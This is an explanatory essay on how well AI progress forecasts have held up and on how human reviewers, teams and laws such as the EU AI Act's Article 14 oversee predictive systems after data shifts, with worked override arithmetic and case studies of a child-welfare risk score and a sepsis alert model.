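AI company leaders have a reason to sound confident because their forecasts help them raise money. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. This financial interest doesn't make the leaders' forecasts wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the measurements they publish than to the dates they predict.

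### Did base rates mislead?

Mathematics gives the clearest example of a comparison class that stopped applying. In 2000 a foundation chose seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered a million dollars for solving each one. People solved one in the next 24 years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of that kind in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

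The respondents may not have reasoned from the human rate, though it would have led them to a similar date. A better reference class might have been the tests that AI failed one year and passed the next. Todd knew that record and still gave only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that needed a new idea. On a looser question, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

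Base rates probably also hurt the superforecasters on AI benchmarks. The obvious base rate there is last year's rise in the score, which is too low a forecast once growth speeds up. Their caution was useful on economic questions, where most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The panel also forecasts broader abilities, which nobody can score yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would arrive. The institute also asked them, for the first time, to update their answers to a question from the panel's first survey in 2025. The benchmark record gives reason to suspect that such forecasts tend to be too late, but general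 ability depends on progress in the slowest field, and all the measured breaks are in the fastest fields.

### Reasons to expect less

METR's latest tests support that distinction. Its November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A forecaster who extends the coding trend to such work is applying a model beyond the data used to fit it.

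A test can also become too easy to measure further progress. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. As models approach the top of a test, their scores flatten, as in the last steps of the invented example, and a trend fitted to raw scores then shows a slowdown caused by the test's upper limit.

Real slowdowns are possible too. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when xAI's Grok 4 was new, argued that spending on reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with spending on pretraining. Once it had caught up, growth would return to the old rate, and the episode would have moved the trend forward by less than a year. Todd finds that progress instead stayed on the faster trend, so a planner who followed this specific and sensible argument would have lowered the forecast for 2026 and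 missed by a wide margin. The argument may still prove right about a later year.

Todd's 18 months also amount to little more than one observation, because the same burst of progress raised the FrontierMath score, the programming score, the task lengths and the revenue. The 2022 tournament adds an earlier period with errors in the same direction, which makes it more believable that forecasters habitually underestimate progress. Correcting for that habit risks overshooting. Todd thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may have been too high.

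The next year of loss data should distinguish between some of the explanations. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up, the yearly fall should shrink back towards 0.022 once the backlog of research and computing power is used up. If AI is now driving the research, the yearly fall should stay near 0.156 or grow. After twelve months the two forecasts will differ by about 0.13, which is more than the total fall since February.

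## People supervising predictive AI after the data have changed

Coffee planners and central bankers can adjust a forecast by any amount, but many predictive AI systems give a yes-or-no answer about one case at a time. Hospital software might warn that a patient is developing a dangerous infection, or county software might mark a report of child neglect for investigation. A nurse or call worker sees the answer and can override it. Many laws require someone in this role as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. Those mistakes become more common after a distribution shift, which is when the safeguard should be most useful.

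### When overriding raises accuracy

With a yes-or-no prediction, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one, and overriding a right answer always gives a wrong one. Let *p* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *h* the share of its wrong answers that the person overrides, and *f* the share of its right answers that the person overrides. Overrides then change accuracy by

*p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *f*,

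which is positive only if *p* is larger than *f* / (*h* + *f*).

Suppose a nurse overrides half of a system's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. These overrides raise accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than 0.1/0.6, or about 17 per cent, of cases. If it is wrong in 5 per cent, then in every 100 cases the nurse corrects 2.5 errors and introduces 9.5, and accuracy falls by 7 points. If a shift in the data raises the error rate to 30 per cent, the nurse corrects 15 errors and introduces 7, and accuracy rises by 8 points, although the nurse is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

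The rule also covers someone who ignores the system. If a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time whatever the system's answer, *h* is 0.75 and *f* is 0.25. The threshold is then 25 per cent, which is the doctor's own error rate.

A shift may change the person's behaviour as well as the system's error rate. The table shows how much that matters.

| Situation | System's error rate (*p*) | Wrong answers overridden (*h*) | Right answers overridden (*f*) | Accuracy, system alone | Accuracy with overrides |
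|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 5% | 50% | 10% | 95% | 88% |
| After it, nurse as skilled as before | 30% | 50% | 10% | 70% | 78% |
| After it, nurse catches fewer errors | 30% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 69% |
| After it, nurse distrusts the system | 30% | 50% | 20% | 70% | 71% |
| System repaired, distrust remains | 5% | 50% | 20% | 95% | 78.5% |

If the nurse catches only a fifth of the errors, the gain after the shift disappears. In the last row, as with the coffee planner's forgotten adjustment, a reaction that made some sense during the shift does more damage once the system works again.

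### Automation bias and outdated experience

People often follow a system's answer even when they have information showing that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe two forms of it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, like a pilot who relies on cockpit warnings instead of checking the instruments. In a commission error, a person acts on a false alarm, for example by ordering an unnecessary invasive test. Earlier studies found that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

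Automation bias lowers *h*, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to drop an algorithm after seeing it err, raises *f*. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where the correct answer can in principle be checked at once, and algorithm aversion in predictions of people's future behavior. A pandemic could plausibly cause both in the same hospital, because busy wards encourage staff to accept what the screen shows, while the system makes mistakes often enough for staff to remember them.

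Staff may also judge the system by how well it used to work. They may have learned in training that it is 95 per cent accurate, but that figure comes from data collected before the shift. In *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out that feedback about accuracy on one dataset becomes unreliable when the system meets data of a different kind. A system that was right 95 per cent of the time also gave its supervisors little practice in spotting errors. A nurse who saw 20 answers a day would typically have seen one wrong answer among them.

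A person's knowledge can go out of date along with the model's. A doctor who learned to recognize bacterial infections from thousands of patients may misread a new virus for the same reason as software trained on those patients.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

The best field evidence that people can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to score each call's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was in the top three levels, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

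The county later discovered that the database had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

Workers did not investigate 34 per cent of the calls marked mandatory, or 43 per cent of those that the correct score would not have marked. They therefore overrode wrong flags more often than right ones, although each override needed a supervisor's signature.

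The difference is modest. By the rule above, these overrides would have brought the flags closer to the recalculated scores only if about 40 per cent or more of the flags had been wrong. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, so the actual share was probably well below that. But this calculation is too harsh on the workers, because the score measures only one of the things they have to consider. A high-risk family may not need another investigation if the county has just finished one.

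Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The county later provided services in more than half of the investigated calls whose scores had been too low, and in 15 per cent of the other investigated calls. These workers made few of the omission errors that automation bias produces.

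De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons. The workers heard the call and could open the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well.

Both conditions are harder to meet after a real distribution shift. In Allegheny County, the tool's inputs were faulty but families and their problems stayed the same, so experienced workers still had good information and instincts. If the causes of neglect had changed, for example because schools had closed and teachers no longer reported concerns, the workers' experience would also have been a worse guide.

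The workers also corrected individual calls but apparently did not find the fault that affected them all. The tool displayed only a score, without the inputs used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if workers had seen the inputs, they might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

### Unfamiliar cases in an experiment

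Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that most experiments are unfair to people because researchers test the AI on the same kind of data they trained it on. They expected people to contribute more when the cases differed from the AI's training data.

Liu and colleagues used three tasks. In two of them, based on the ICPSR and COMPAS datasets, participants predicted from a short profile whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release. In the third, BIOS, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers set aside defendants from a different age range, or biographies of a different length, from those in the training data. This imitates covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases, which Chiang and Yin (2021) also studied in *You'd Better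 Stop!* Each task had 1,296 online participants, who judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the accuracy of people without help and of the AI alone.

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

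The AI became less accurate on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks. In both tasks about defendants, people's accuracy also fell by about five points, to only slightly better than a coin toss. People nearly matched the AI or passed it, but mainly because the AI had become so much less accurate.

On familiar cases, participants who had help from the AI did worse than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller, but no form of help made people significantly more accurate than the AI. In the ICPSR task, participants rejected more of the AI's wrong answers when the cases were unfamiliar, as Liu and colleagues had hoped. In most versions of the experiment, they also rejected more of its right answers, so both *h* and *f* rose and the extra scepticism helped little. In the BIOS task, they accepted about as many wrong answers on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones.

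Some participants could change a detail of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. They found the AI more useful in the tasks about defendants, but they were no better at rejecting its mistakes. In a survey, they also put more emphasis on traits such as age and race.

The participants were members of the public who had probably never made such a decision before, and they had no information about what had changed. A probation officer who knew that a new law had altered who came before the court would have had more to offer. *Evaluating Prediction-Based Interventions with Human Decision Makers in Mind* explains that experimental design choices can also bias participants and so change the measured effect. Someone who has just seen an AI fail several times in ten minutes may override it more readily than a nurse who has relied on it for two years. The values of *h* and *f* from an experiment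 may therefore not hold in a hospital ward.

### When the person is better than the system

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone in that experiment, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

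When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person lowered performance (effect size −0.54). When the person was better, the combination outperformed both (0.46). The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen, participant pool and AI accuracy in several tasks.

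| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time in both tasks, so the difference must come from *h* and *f*. With birds, people raised accuracy by 17 points, so they corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. With hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

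A shift in the data could move a job from one row to the other if it makes the AI perform worse but leaves the person's skill intact. This is an inference, because the review compares different tasks and doesn't follow one task through a change. Liu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their participants performed as well as the AI on unfamiliar defendants but still gained no significant benefit from working with it.

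The review's benchmark is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers identify it by scoring both, but a hospital in the first month of a pandemic doesn't know whether its staff or its software is now more accurate. In the hotel experiment, using both was 4 points worse than using the AI alone and 14 points better than using the person alone. For a manager who can't tell which is better, using both limits the damage from guessing wrong.

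Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They excluded simple predictive models, so the findings are indirect evidence about risk scores, but they make it less likely that the 2024 pattern was limited to older AI.

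Human-AI combinations did better in the new data when the person and the AI each handled separate parts of the job. The researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The result fits the earlier finding that people help more when asked only for what the model lacks.

### Turning off the alerts

American hospitals faced a large and sudden shift in early 2020. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case.

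| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the system was alerting too often, and the hospital paused it three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

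Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts were probably justified. The pause may have deprived some patients of an early warning. But the researchers point out that even accurate alerts interrupt busy staff, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis for bacterial infections, so it may not have suited patients with a virus.

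Counting mistakes is a poor way to judge overrides of sepsis alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results for nearly 32,000 hospital stays, 3.3 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model identified 62 per cent of those cases and gave about six false alerts for every true one. A nurse who ignored every alert would be right about six times out of seven but would miss every septic patient the model had identified.

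The rule needs a weight for the more serious mistake. If ignoring a true alert does *k* times as much harm as answering a false one, overriding helps only if

*p* × *h* > *k* × (1 − *p*) × *f*,

where *p* is now the share of alerts that are false. Ignoring everything makes *h* and *f* both 1, so it is justified only if *k* is below about six. Now suppose that a new disease doubles the rate of false alerts among patients without sepsis. There are then about 12 false alerts for every true one, and ignoring them all does less harm than answering them if *k* is below 12. The system still finds as many septic patients as before, but each alert deserves less of a nurse's time.

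### What a team can see that one person cannot

Michigan's nurses were most useful when they reported a pattern to people who could switch off the system. Overriding a single alert would not have reduced the number of alerts the next day. A team that tracks results across all cases can retrain the system, change its alert threshold, or withdraw it.

A team also has more evidence than one person. Suppose a nurse learns the outcomes of ten cases a week and raises a concern if the system got two or more wrong. If the normal error rate is 5 per cent, the nurse will raise a false concern in about 9 per cent of weeks. If the rate jumps to 30 per cent, the nurse will miss the change in 15 per cent of weeks. Four nurses who pool their 40 cases and raise a concern at six or more errors will be wrong in only about 1 per cent of weeks in either situation. Automatic change detectors in factories use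 pooled records of this kind.

A pooled record also shows where the errors are. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have a new disease, and the system is wrong about 80 per cent of them but only 5 per cent of the others. A nurse who overrides half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. A team that spots the pattern and tells everyone to reverse the system's answer for patients with the disease raises it by 12, because one fact corrects many predictions, as in the example of the burned-down cinema.

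But outcomes often arrive late. The child-welfare tool predicts what will happen to a child over the following months, so a team that waited for errors would notice a problem months late. In the meantime, the team can monitor the system's inputs, which would have revealed the false zeros in Allegheny County, or the share of cases the system flags, which doubled within three weeks in the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied.

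It can also track how often staff override the system, although that signal may fail when the team most needs it. In the example at the start, the system is six times as likely to be wrong after the data shift, and the nurse's overrides rise from 12 to 22 per cent of all answers, which a manager would notice. But if automation bias cuts the share of errors the nurse catches from 50 to 20 per cent, the override rate rises only to 13 per cent, which looks almost normal.

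### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, has a rule on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as well as listed uses such as hiring and credit decisions. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

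- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

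If two checkers judge independently, each catching half of the false matches and wrongly rejecting a tenth of the true ones, and a match is rejected when either rejects it, together they catch 75 per cent of the false matches and reject 19 per cent of the true ones. This is more accurate than accepting every match only if more than 20 per cent of the matches are false, a slightly higher threshold than for one checker. The second check is worth having mainly where a false match does far more harm than a missed one, as when it leads to a wrongful arrest. If both checkers trust the system too much, they will tend to miss the same false matches, and the second will add little.

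These requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

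Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. After a structural break, a bank that redesigned its old credit model to fit the new conditions would come under the rules, but it might stay outside them if it kept running the old model. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on newer data would count as a significant change.

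Article 14 of the AI Act lets people override a system but does not require anyone to show that their overrides improve its decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has. A regulator enforcing the article's clause on automation bias would also probably struggle to prove that a nurse had not been "aware" of a tendency to trust the software.

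### Ben Green's criticism

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents from around the world. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that use facial recognition. Green concludes that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask.

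He thinks the policies also do harm. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm because a person will check it, and when it fails, the blame falls on that person instead of the supplier or the officials who bought it. The table of override rates gives this argument some support when the data have shifted. An agency could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every decision, even if the reviews were making the decisions slightly worse.

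The strongest evidence against Green comes from Allegheny County's call workers, who caught errors in a real and serious job. But they had the original records and a supervisor to consult, and few of the policies Green criticises guarantee anything similar. Another objection is that much of his evidence comes from tests on familiar data, where systems make few mistakes for people to correct. Liu and colleagues designed an experiment to remove that disadvantage, and people still didn't beat the AI.

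Human review can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit or goes to jail may be owed a decision by a person who can hear about their circumstances, even if the software would make fewer mistakes on average. Green accepts the value of that discretion, and he doesn't want agencies to hand decisions over to algorithms or to give up algorithms altogether. He objects to lawmakers relying on individual reviewers to make a bad system safe.

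Under the institutional oversight he proposes, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it and give evidence that its plan for human review works. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Article 14 goes part of the way by requiring that staff can monitor a system and stop it, but it does not require evidence that human review works.

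Green's approval comes before the algorithm goes into use, while a structural break comes afterwards. Evidence that staff improved the decisions in 2019 would have been a poor guide to April 2020, because the system's error rate and the staff's ability to spot its errors could both have changed. To cover this, an agency's plan would need to name the figures it will watch, the level at which it will suspend the system, and who has the authority to suspend it. Michigan's hospital had someone who could pause the alerts, but pausing them still took more than three weeks.
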